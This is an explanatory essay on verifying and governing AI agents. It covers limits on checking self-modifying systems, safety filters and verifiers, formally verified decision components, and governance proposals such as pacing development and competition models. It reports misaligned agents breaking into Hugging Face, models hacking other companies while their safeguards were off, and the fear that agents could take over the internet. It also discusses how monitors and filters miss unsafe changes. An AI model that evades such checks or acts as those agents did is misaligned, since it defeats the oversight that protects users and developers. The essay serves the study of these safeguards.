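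People can solve the problem only because G doesn't consult them. A could also prove that G finishes if A is accurate, but it can't announce that G finishes without changing what G does. A second AI system that trusted A could announce it safely. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a similar remedy, in which developers extend A to handle G, but reply that the extended version has its own unsolvable program. A pair of systems has one too: a program that consults both and runs for ever if either certifies that it finishes. This limit applies to any fixed set of checkers and doesn't show that humans have a special talent. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the older argument, by John Lucas and Roger Penrose, that no machine can match human mathematical insight.

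Their definition of human-level reasoning is also strict, since failing on one problem disqualifies a system. They mention that many advanced chess programs still misjudge some positions that experts find fairly easy. By the same standard, those programs don't judge chess positions at a human level, although they beat every human player.

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider whether allowing some error avoids the theorem. They take a system A that answers at random, and let p be the chance that it answers "finishes" about a given program. They call A calibrated if, whenever p is above zero, the program's actual chance of finishing is within 0.25 of p. (A matching rule covers the answer "doesn't finish".) Their new program repeatedly asks A whether the program itself finishes, until it can tell with 99% confidence whether p is above or below 0.5. If p seems to be above 0.5, the program runs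 for ever, and if below, it stops.

| Chance p that A answers "finishes" | Chance that the program finishes | Chance that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 10% | 25% to 75% |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 99% | Less than 75% |
| 0 | At least 99% | No requirement |

Only the last row is consistent, so a calibrated system never answers that this program finishes, even though the program finishes at least 99% of the time.

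This definition of calibration relaxes the demand for accuracy less than it seems to, because it has to hold for every program. Calibration is normally an average over many cases, so a weather forecaster can be badly wrong about one day and still be well calibrated over a year. A system calibrated in that ordinary sense could be wrong about this one program without any contradiction.

A time limit doesn't avoid the problem either. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that provably doesn't finish within T steps, although A can't confirm this unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. People can give a short proof however large T is. This time-limited version makes the theorem relevant to real computers, which never run for ever. But every one of these programs has to consult its own checker. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that this may not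 be far-fetched once systems have general abilities. For now, a bank could refuse any payment program that calls the checker.

### Certifying a system for ever

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying system will always be safe. It builds on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

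Suppose a program runs another program and then empties a bank account. It does harm only if the other program finishes. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita applies this to a system with a rule for turning each version of itself into the next. For a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide for every version whether the next update will preserve its safety status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

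The paper concedes that this does not make self-modifying systems unsafe. Whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question that no theorem about all systems can settle. One can also check a single fixed system with finitely many states by searching through them all, though this may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

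Rice's theorem also allows for a checker that is never wrong and certifies many programs, provided it can sometimes return "don't know". A developer who gets that result can simplify the program and try again. However, the checker will fail to certify some safe programs.

The step from Gumbau Mezquita's theorem to the conclusion has a gap. The theorem is about whether an update preserves a system's status, safe or unsafe. The proof relies on not knowing the current version's status, whereas the conclusion is about a version people already know to be safe. In the paper's example, a program has the required property if it gives an answer for every input, and the update makes it answer only when the input is 0. Anyone who knows that the current version has the property can tell at once that the next version won't.

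Other updates do cause the difficulty the paper describes. Suppose tomorrow's update to the email agent will switch on a routine that empties the account if some long computation ever finishes. Knowing that the agent is safe today doesn't show whether it will be safe after the update, and no algorithm can determine for every such computation whether it will finish. The conclusion therefore holds for some update rules, but not for all those that meet the theorem's conditions.

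A system doesn't have to stop changing to keep a guarantee, either. If every payment passes through software that Moon and Varshney's method has verified, the agent behind it can rewrite itself completely and still be unable to pay more than £200 to an unlisted payee. It just can't be allowed to rewrite the payment software. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restrictions like this can put a system outside the theorem, and lists what each way of containing an agent gives up:

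| Method | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|
| A fixed monitor that allows only certain actions or updates | Everything outside those limits |
| A proof of safety before each action | Time, and safe actions whose proofs are too long |
| Planning only a few steps ahead | Long-term strategy |
| No access to networks or machinery | Most of its influence on the world |
| Supervision by another general system | Nothing, but the supervisor is equally hard to certify |

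The paper also argues that a weaker supervisor will always have blind spots, because a check that finishes can examine only finitely many cases. This is true of a supervisor that only watches what the agent does, but not of one that reads the agent's code and proves things about it, since a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does.

### Filtering proposed changes

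Developers could settle for statistical evidence and use it to filter the changes a system proposes to itself. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a filter could work indefinitely. To do so, it would have to let through an unlimited number of safe changes over unlimited time, but only a limited number of unsafe ones on average.

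Scrivens proves that no filter can meet both demands if safe and unsafe changes overlap in everything it measures. The proof assumes that the share of unsafe changes accepted at step n falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p greater than 1. Scrivens acknowledges that a filter might meet both demands if this share falls more slowly, for instance as 1/(n ln² n). The result with practical consequences is a separate one, which limits what a filter can achieve over any fixed number of steps.

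Suppose the filter gives every change a score. The scores of unsafe changes form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of safe changes form a bell curve with the same standard deviation but an average of Δ, called the separation. The filter accepts any change that scores above a threshold t. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.

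- The share of unsafe changes accepted is δ = 1 − Φ(t) = Φ(−t), so −t = Φ⁻¹(δ).
- The share of safe changes accepted is 1 − Φ(t − Δ) = Φ(Δ − t) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ).

No other filter does better at the same δ. If the developers will tolerate one expected mistake in a million decisions, δ is 0.000001 and Φ⁻¹(δ) is about −4.753. With a separation of 1, the best filter accepts a share Φ(−3.753) of the safe changes, or about 87 in a million, so it would block nearly all improvement.

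With a separation of 5, the share is Φ(0.247), or about 60%. The formula is the same, but the practical conclusion is completely different:

| Separation | Chance that a random safe change outscores a random unsafe one | Safe changes accepted, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 76% | 87 |
| 2 | 92% | 2,900 |
| 3 | 98% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 226,000 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 597,000 |

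A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), measured how well safe changes can be told apart from unsafe ones in three simulated robots, and found separations of only 0.059 to 0.091. It also tested filters on artificial data with separations of up to 2, and no filter met both demands. But the changes in the robot experiments were random adjustments to a small controller, whereas people who improve an email agent choose their changes for a reason and can test each one at length.

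Averaging the scores from k independent tests multiplies the separation by √k, so 25 tests with a separation of 1 each would give a combined separation of 5. If each test had a separation of 0.09, reaching 5 would take about 3,100 tests. These figures are optimistic, because real tests tend to miss the same problems. An unsafe change that misbehaves only outside the tests would score well no matter how many tests were run.

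The formula also shows why the long-run theorem holds at any separation. If the developers still tolerate only one expected mistake, but over a trillion decisions, the filter could accept only about 2% of safe changes even with a separation of 5. Whether this matters depends on how many changes a system will go through and how bad a single mistake would be.

### Accepting only small changes

Scrivens proposes replacing the filter with a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change. The verifier starts from a controller that keeps a simulated robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. If changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d, then any change smaller than m/L is safe, because it moves the path by less than m. In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, so the verifier accepted changes smaller than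 about 0.0073.

The verifier takes little compute to run, but it allows only very small changes. The random changes used to test filters on the same controller had a typical size of about 0.155, over 20 times the permitted distance, so the verifier would have rejected practically all of them. It accepted all 500 changes that were 30 times smaller. To go further, the system has to repeat the slow, full safety test on its new version and measure a new permitted distance from there.

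The guarantee has been proved only for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, far fewer than language models have. The permitted distance also shrank from 0.0090 with 84 parameters to 0.00003 with 17,408. For larger models, Scrivens estimated L by experiment and added a safety factor, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. In a test on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "safe" meant only that the model hadn't become much worse at predicting text. An email agent could pass that test and still follow an attacker's instructions. A test on a model with 7.6 billion parameters found no violations in 200 steps, but Scrivens says it validates the mechanism and not the definition of safety.

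The difference between a filter and a verifier is also smaller than these papers suggest. The theorem covers every yes-or-no rule, and "accept changes smaller than 0.0073" is a yes-or-no rule. The theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for this rule because no change that small is unsafe, so the overlap that the theorem assumes is missing. Developers can use the proof to find such a region, where no changes are unsafe.

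### Does checking cost as much as doing?

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes a "governance trilemma": an agent with a fixed computing budget can't have the greatest possible capability, performance and security at once. Performance here means the share of the budget that goes to useful work:

performance = cost of the work ÷ (cost of the work + cost of checking it)

If checking the work takes at least as many resources as doing it, performance can't exceed one half. With k independent checkers that each repeat the work, it can't exceed 1/(k + 1). Zhou says in the introduction that the paper proves the trilemma, but later presents it as an informal observation with proof sketches and leaves a rigorous proof to future work.

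The argument assumes that the only general way to check an agent's output is to run the same computation again. This is reasonable if the question is whether a particular model produced the output, but most safety questions are easier. Finding two factors of 2,021 takes trial and error, but checking that 43 × 47 = 2,021 takes one multiplication. Lean's kernel can check a proof with far less computation than agents need to find one, and software can compare a payment with a spending limit without repeating any of the agent's reasoning.

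A checker that has to repeat an agent's work can repeat just a sample of it. If a share ε of the agent's outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 5%, a bank that checks 100 outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% are wrong. If the agent produced 10,000 outputs, these checks add only 1% to the computation, but nearly 300 outputs could still be wrong. The bank should therefore check every large payment and sample only the small ones. Zhou uses the same reasoning to limit undetected errors, which makes the trilemma look more like a gradual trade-off than three fixed choices.

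Zhou makes an exception for agents with limited tools. If a tool has a finite set of inputs and outputs, developers can list the valid pairs in advance, and checking becomes a quick lookup. This seems too optimistic for web search, one of the paper's examples, because nobody can list the right results of every search. Another option is a secure chip that produces a signed record of what it ran. This avoids the extra computation, but the bank must trust the chip's manufacturer.

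### Building an agent that people can verify

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle any program. Developers need to check only their own program, and they can write it so that it is easier to check. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, do this by separating the component that makes the important decisions from the control systems and machinery that carry them out. The deciding component has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A model checker, which is software that works through every possible run of a program, gives this component every combination of incoming information and tests its decisions against a written requirement.

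This is feasible because the deciding component uses simple facts, such as whether a threshold has been reached, rather than exact sensor readings. An email agent might decide on each bill using five yes-or-no facts: whether the payee is listed, the amount is within the limit, the bill is a duplicate, the user disputes it, and the user has approved it. These facts have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

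Suppose the agent pays a bill if the user has approved it, or if the payee is listed, the amount is within the limit and the bill isn't a duplicate. It must never pay a disputed bill without approval. The model checker would find that the agent breaks this requirement when a disputed, unapproved bill passes the payee, amount and duplicate tests. The developer could add the missing condition and check all 32 cases again.

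Fisher and colleagues verify what an agent chooses given its beliefs, rather than the outcome of that choice. They argue that nobody can guarantee outcomes, because no one has a perfect model of the world. Their central requirement is that an agent never pursues a goal it believes will lead to something bad. For example, they verified that a rescue robot leaves an area only if it believes it has found a survivor or that the area is empty, though the robot may still miss somebody buried under rubble.

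They also applied the method to a satellite and an unmanned aircraft. They couldn't prove that the satellite always stays on its path, because a broken fuel line might push it off, but they did prove that it tries to return once it detects that it has left the path. A failed proof exposed a fault that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. For the aircraft, they translated three rules from British aviation regulations into logic, including the rule that aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. They verified that the component that makes the aircraft's decisions follows these rules.

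Agents verified this way are less general. Fisher and colleagues want explicit reasons for each decision, which neural networks don't readily provide, and they had not yet dealt in detail with agents that learn or make new plans. A developer could use a language model to read the bills and leave the decision to a small, verified component. That agent would never pay a bill it had recorded as disputed. But if the model misclassified a complaint as a thank-you note, the agent would pay the disputed bill without violating the guarantee. The agent also couldn't follow an unusual request that the five facts don't describe.

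Newer work extends proofs to more of the system, but these proofs also have limits. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes computer-checked guarantees for software built around language models, including some about agents' actions. One certificate concerns how much editing a text changes the numerical representation that the software uses. The certificate is never wrong, but it applies only when a certain inequality holds. In tests, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. Developers would need another protection for inputs that the certificate doesn't cover.

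Separate guarantees may also fail when combined, as *CAGE* (2026) proves for agents that act on uncertain information from their tools. Suppose the email agent may pay up to £200 to an approved supplier and up to £150 to a new one. The model that reads the bills may misread the amount by up to £30 and may mistake a new supplier for an approved one. It reads a bill as £140 from an approved supplier. If only the amount is wrong, the bill is for at most £170, which is within the £200 limit. If only the supplier is wrong, £140 is within the £150 limit. Checking for each error separately would therefore allow the payment, but if both readings are wrong, the agent could pay a new supplier £170, which is over the £150 limit. Checking for both errors together would prevent this, but it would stop every payment that the model reads as more than £120, including many safe ones.

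## Should safety and evaluation advance first, or at the same pace as capability?

Proving that an agent can't exceed a payment limit can protect a bank's customers, but the agent's developers must still decide what to work on next and how fast. Under the AI-45° Law, capability and safety should rise together, while the company Safe Superintelligence promises to keep safety ahead. Others would favour safety research, make agents reliable before giving them longer jobs, slow capability development, restrict what agents may do alone, or prepare society for agents that go wrong. Competition between developers makes most of these plans harder to carry out.

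### Favouring research that mostly improves safety

Differential progress means advancing safety more than capability, without necessarily slowing capability research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend this approach to safety researchers. They argue that greater intelligence can make a system either safer or more dangerous, so a method that improves both safety and capability has an unclear overall effect. They call the gain in capability a "capabilities externality" and want safety researchers to keep it small.

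This is a criticism of some well-known safety work. Training a model on human preferences, for example, also tends to make it more capable, because people prefer smarter answers. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which is ordinary capability research. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore suggest working on honesty and calibration instead. Capability research can also improve safety. An agent that plans further ahead can reach harder goals but may also be more careful to avoid irreversible actions.

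They advise researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety and general capability, and to aim for a better balance between the two. They describe this balance as a ratio, "so to speak", but a literal ratio would be a poor target. If an agent's safety score fell from 80 to 72 and its capability score from 80 to 40, the ratio would rise from 1 to 1.8, even though the agent had become worse at both.

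Their own example uses a better test. More accurate image-recognition models are usually also better at detecting unusual inputs, and Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method makes a model better at this than its accuracy would predict. Suppose that among existing email agents, every 10 extra points of bills paid correctly come with 4 extra points of forged invoices refused:

| Agent | Bills paid correctly | Forgeries refused | Forgeries refused, as predicted by the trend |
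|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| With a better invoice reader | 80% | 53% | 54% |
| With a check on payees | 70% | 58% | 50% |

Both changes lead to more refusals, but only the payee check makes the agent safer than the trend predicts. This test avoids the AI-45° Law's problem with units, because rescaling either score also rescales the trend. However, the result depends on which agents the researcher uses to establish the trend.

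Developers most readily adopt safety methods that also make their products more useful. This complicates differential progress, because a researcher who avoided every gain in capability might skip those methods.

Another objection is that safety researchers need more capable systems to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that other people will build the capable systems anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives this objection more weight. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 to study the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Each view fits some problems, since researchers in 2022 could study how to detect unusual inputs but could not study break-ins by teams of agents.

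### Making agents reliable first

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want individual agents to be reliable, to run for long periods and to improve themselves, and they make reliability a precondition for the other two. They say that developers have built agents by trial and error, and they look for better principles in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication.

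One reason for this order is goal drift. As an agent's record fills with emails, results and error messages, its original instructions have less influence on what it does. Wang and colleagues propose a fast process that keeps restoring the goal and a slow one that revises the goal, or asks a person, when the agent repeatedly drifts from it. If an email agent loses track of its spending limit within a day, running it for a month gives it more chances to overspend, and letting it rewrite its own instructions could make the mistake permanent.

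But one of the laws they borrow suggests that reliability itself depends on capability. The law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated, measures variety as the logarithm of the number of states a system can be in. If the environment has variety V(E) and the regulator has variety V(R), then the variety that remains in the outcome is at least

V(E) − V(R)

Suppose bills come in eight kinds that need different treatment, and the agent has only two possible responses. In base-2 logarithms, V(E) is 3 and V(R) is 1, so the outcome has a variety of at least 2, which means at least four different outcomes. The user wants only one outcome, which is that every bill is settled correctly. To handle all the bills reliably, the agent needs more responses and the ability to tell more kinds of bill apart, so it has to become more capable.

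Developers have to keep improving reliability as agents take on longer jobs, because longer jobs require a lower failure rate per action. A workable rule would set a reliability target for each length of job and let an agent move on to longer jobs as it meets the targets. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved slowly, so this rule could restrict many agents to short jobs for years. Meeting the targets also wouldn't be enough for safety, because an agent that leaks the same customer records every time is consistent but dangerous.

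### Slowing capability

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow the growth of capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the July break-in at Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over "the entire internet". He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

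Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check a company's training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

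His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. This would give regulators a way to enforce safety advancing at the same pace as capability. The essay doesn't propose values for the thresholds, so a government agency would have to make the hardest decisions.

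Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027.

A wait of this kind delays the next model by less than its full length, because developers can keep working with the old one. Suppose they need 200 days to build a successor with the old model's help and 100 days with the new model's. In a 60-day wait they finish 30% of the work, and the rest takes 70 days, so the successor arrives after 130 days:

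| Length of wait | Time to build the successor | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | None |
| 14 days | 107 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 130 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 145 days | 45 days |

If the old model would take only 110 days, a 60-day wait would delay the successor by less than six days. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model would speed it up most, which is what a limit on self-improvement should do. Either way, researchers get 60 days to examine the new model.

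*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the first essay and promised to admit outside evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build more capable systems.

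Some critics think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports outside audits but doubts they will have consequences. He says evaluators haven't received all the access they were promised, and he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build advanced AI safely. Others worry that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from competition.

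Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause the development of advanced AI, outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

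The best argument for a ban is that nobody would have to judge whether safety had kept up with capability, but someone would still have to define the banned systems. A broad definition could cover agents people already use, as Reason's headline suggests, while a narrow one would let developers come very close to a dangerous system. An American law also wouldn't stop developers in other countries.

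### Limiting what agents may do alone

Developers could instead keep improving models but restrict how much agents do without a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), argue that the risks to people grow as people give agents more control. They rank systems by autonomy, from models that don't affect what a program does next to agents that write and run their own code, and they oppose building the most autonomous kind. As a warning, they cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported a huge Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

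A company can adopt this restriction today. A bank could use the most capable model available in its email agent and still let the agent only draft payments. But customers would have to approve every payment, and they may stop reading what they approve. A ban based on autonomy alone could also forbid harmless work. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote and ran code with little human direction, but they had no access to bank accounts.

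The computer scientist Takayuki Osogami proposed in 2025 that governments regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take without human involvement. Existing rules often use the amount of computing power used to train a model, which Osogami considers a poor measure of danger for agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they work. A regulator could also check the length of a sequence from an agent's records, without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

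The number of actions is still only a rough guide. An email agent can read 1,000 messages without harm and then empty an account with a single payment. A developer could also evade a limit by having the agent write one program that performs 100 actions. A rule that considered both the number of actions and the agent's access would work better. For example, a bank might let its agent read any number of messages but make only five payments before a person reviews them.

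### Preparing institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They therefore urge institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against drastic measures to control superintelligence, arguing that these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

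A bank might build resilience by holding the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours. The hold would protect a customer from a forged invoice whether a careless agent, a hijacked one or the customer made the payment. The bank wouldn't have to redesign it for each new model, and it would work even if an agent's developers had ignored every safety rule.

Resilience works less well when the harm is permanent or spreads faster than people can respond. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that our ability to cope might be zero if we lost control of a powerful AI system. Institutions also change slowly, so resilience may depend on how fast capability advances. Amodei gives this as another reason to slow down, because the public needs time to decide how to use AI.

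### How competition can use up a safety gain

Safety research might fail to make AI safer even if it succeeds technically. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The cause is risk compensation, where people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Competition makes this worse because a company can get ahead of its rivals by taking more risk. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a model of this trade-off by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022).

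A simplified version of a related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows how this can happen. Two companies sell competing email agents. Each chooses a level of performance, p, which it can raise by giving its agent more freedom and fewer checks.

- The chance that company 1 wins the market is p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂).
- The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are A ÷ p, where A is the quality of the safety methods that both companies know.
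- The winner gets 1 if neither company causes a disaster. After a disaster there is no prize, and each company loses 2.

Suppose the companies have equal performance, and each has a chance k of causing a disaster. If one raises its performance by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.25 percentage points, and its chance of avoiding a disaster falls by about k percent. A disaster would leave it worse off by 2.5, made up of the loss of 2 and its half share in a prize of 1. It stops raising performance when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

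0.25 = 2.5 × k, so k = 0.1

The quality of the safety methods, A, has no effect on this result. Each company accepts a 10% risk, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Odds of 9 to 1 mean that p = A ÷ 9, so doubling the quality of the safety methods doubles performance and leaves the risk unchanged. The table also assumes that raising performance above 3 is impossible:

| Quality of safety methods | Performance the companies choose | Risk of disaster | Risk if performance had stayed at 1 |
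|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 18 | 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 36 | 3 | 15% | 5% |
| 72 | 3 | 8% | 3% |

The first breakthrough makes the agents more powerful but no safer. Later ones reduce the risk because the companies have reached the limit and can't turn all the gain into performance. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the limit.

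The gain disappears only under particular assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which companies offset part of the gain by developing AI faster. Making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan considers, faster development offsets 26–34% of the gain.

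Jensen and colleagues also allow for markets in which only safe products sell. Their example is self-driving cars, whose buyers want both performance and safety. In such a market, a company has much less reason to give up safety for performance.

Gains in capability can also lead developers to give safety higher priority, as Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out. If an email agent already does nearly everything its users want, its developer gains less from making it slightly more useful and may prefer to make it safer. Predicting whether progress on one goal will help the other therefore requires knowing how developers will use the gain.

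Trager (2025) recommends verification as a remedy in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*. Suppose the two companies agree to keep performance at 1 after safety methods improve from 9 to 18. The risk falls to 10%, and each still has an even chance of winning. But either could gain by secretly raising its performance, so each needs to verify that the other complies. Trager notes that checking a system someone else controls involves all the technical difficulties of checking one's own, plus problems of trust.

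Governments might also subsidize the more careful company. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one company makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to a company that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals.

### Can rivals slow down together?

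Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down out of self-interest. In their model, safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the companies' top speed, and a disaster can happen only while the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. Each company's profit grows at a rate c if both develop at full speed, and at gc if both keep exactly to safety's pace.

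Let r be the rate at which the companies discount future profits. In the simplest case, racing ahead of safety carries a constant risk of disaster, λ per year. The value of each course to a company, compared with its current annual profit, is

- racing: 1 ÷ (r − c + λ)
- keeping to safety's pace: 1 ÷ (r − gc)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ, the annual risk from racing, is greater than (1 − g)c, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If c is 10% a year and safety advances at half their top speed, both companies do better by pacing once the risk from racing exceeds 5% a year. If safety advances at 90% of their top speed, that threshold falls to 1%. The companies therefore give up less by pacing when safety research is faster.

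Each company still has to decide what to do if its rival races. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so companies may race only because each expects the other to. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that secretly races can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

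Gan's model of three companies gives less reason for hope about voluntary restraint. If the companies race, they get through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than such a rule, because its rivals slow down only partly or not at all. These figures come from an imagined scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan also adjusted the model so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research.

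*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Gan notes that the agreement sets no limit on speed and no penalties. In the model, the agreement's audits could reduce risk, but they wouldn't slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

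An agreement on speed might also be illegal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that AI companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while governments prepare laws. Six days after Amodei published the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

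Publicly supporting an idea doesn't prove that companies agreed to act on it, but the suit shows why they may hesitate to make each other promises about the pace of development. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid much of the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on limits among themselves.

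Regulators would also need to see what happens inside the companies. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, a research organisation. Chan said that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this may have contributed to recent incidents, but didn't name any. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models hacked other companies. This confirms the problem in those tests but doesn't show how common it is in other internal work.

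If Chan is right, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model comes too late. The bank could insist on a safe email agent while the agent's developer used a more capable version with fewer safeguards to build its successor. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require companies to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it.

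### Concentrating the cost on the riskiest actions

Competition matters less if safety is cheap, and one way to make it cheaper is to spend heavily on only a few actions. Suppose that a developer has several specially tested models examine an action before the agent takes it, which makes the action 100 times as expensive. If a share f of all actions gets this treatment, the total cost is multiplied by 1 + 99f:

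| Share of actions examined | Total cost, compared with examining none |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10.9 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If the developer checks only 0.1% of actions, it pays about 10% more and might stay competitive. The proposal depends on the developer finding the dangerous actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless actions. The developer would then check about 1.1% of all actions, and the cost would roughly double. The other 10% of dangerous actions would go ahead without the expensive check, however good that check was.

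A developer can avoid relying on such a filter by designing the agent so that only one tool can move money, and examining every payment over £200. Companies already limit employees in a similar way, by giving only a few direct access to the bank account. The same approach might suit major decisions about training a new model, which are few and easy to identify. It works less well for privacy, because an email agent can leak a customer's records in an ordinary reply to a supplier. If replies make up a tenth of its actions, examining all of them would make the agent more than ten times as expensive to run.

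## How can a research agenda for agents be honest about conflicts?

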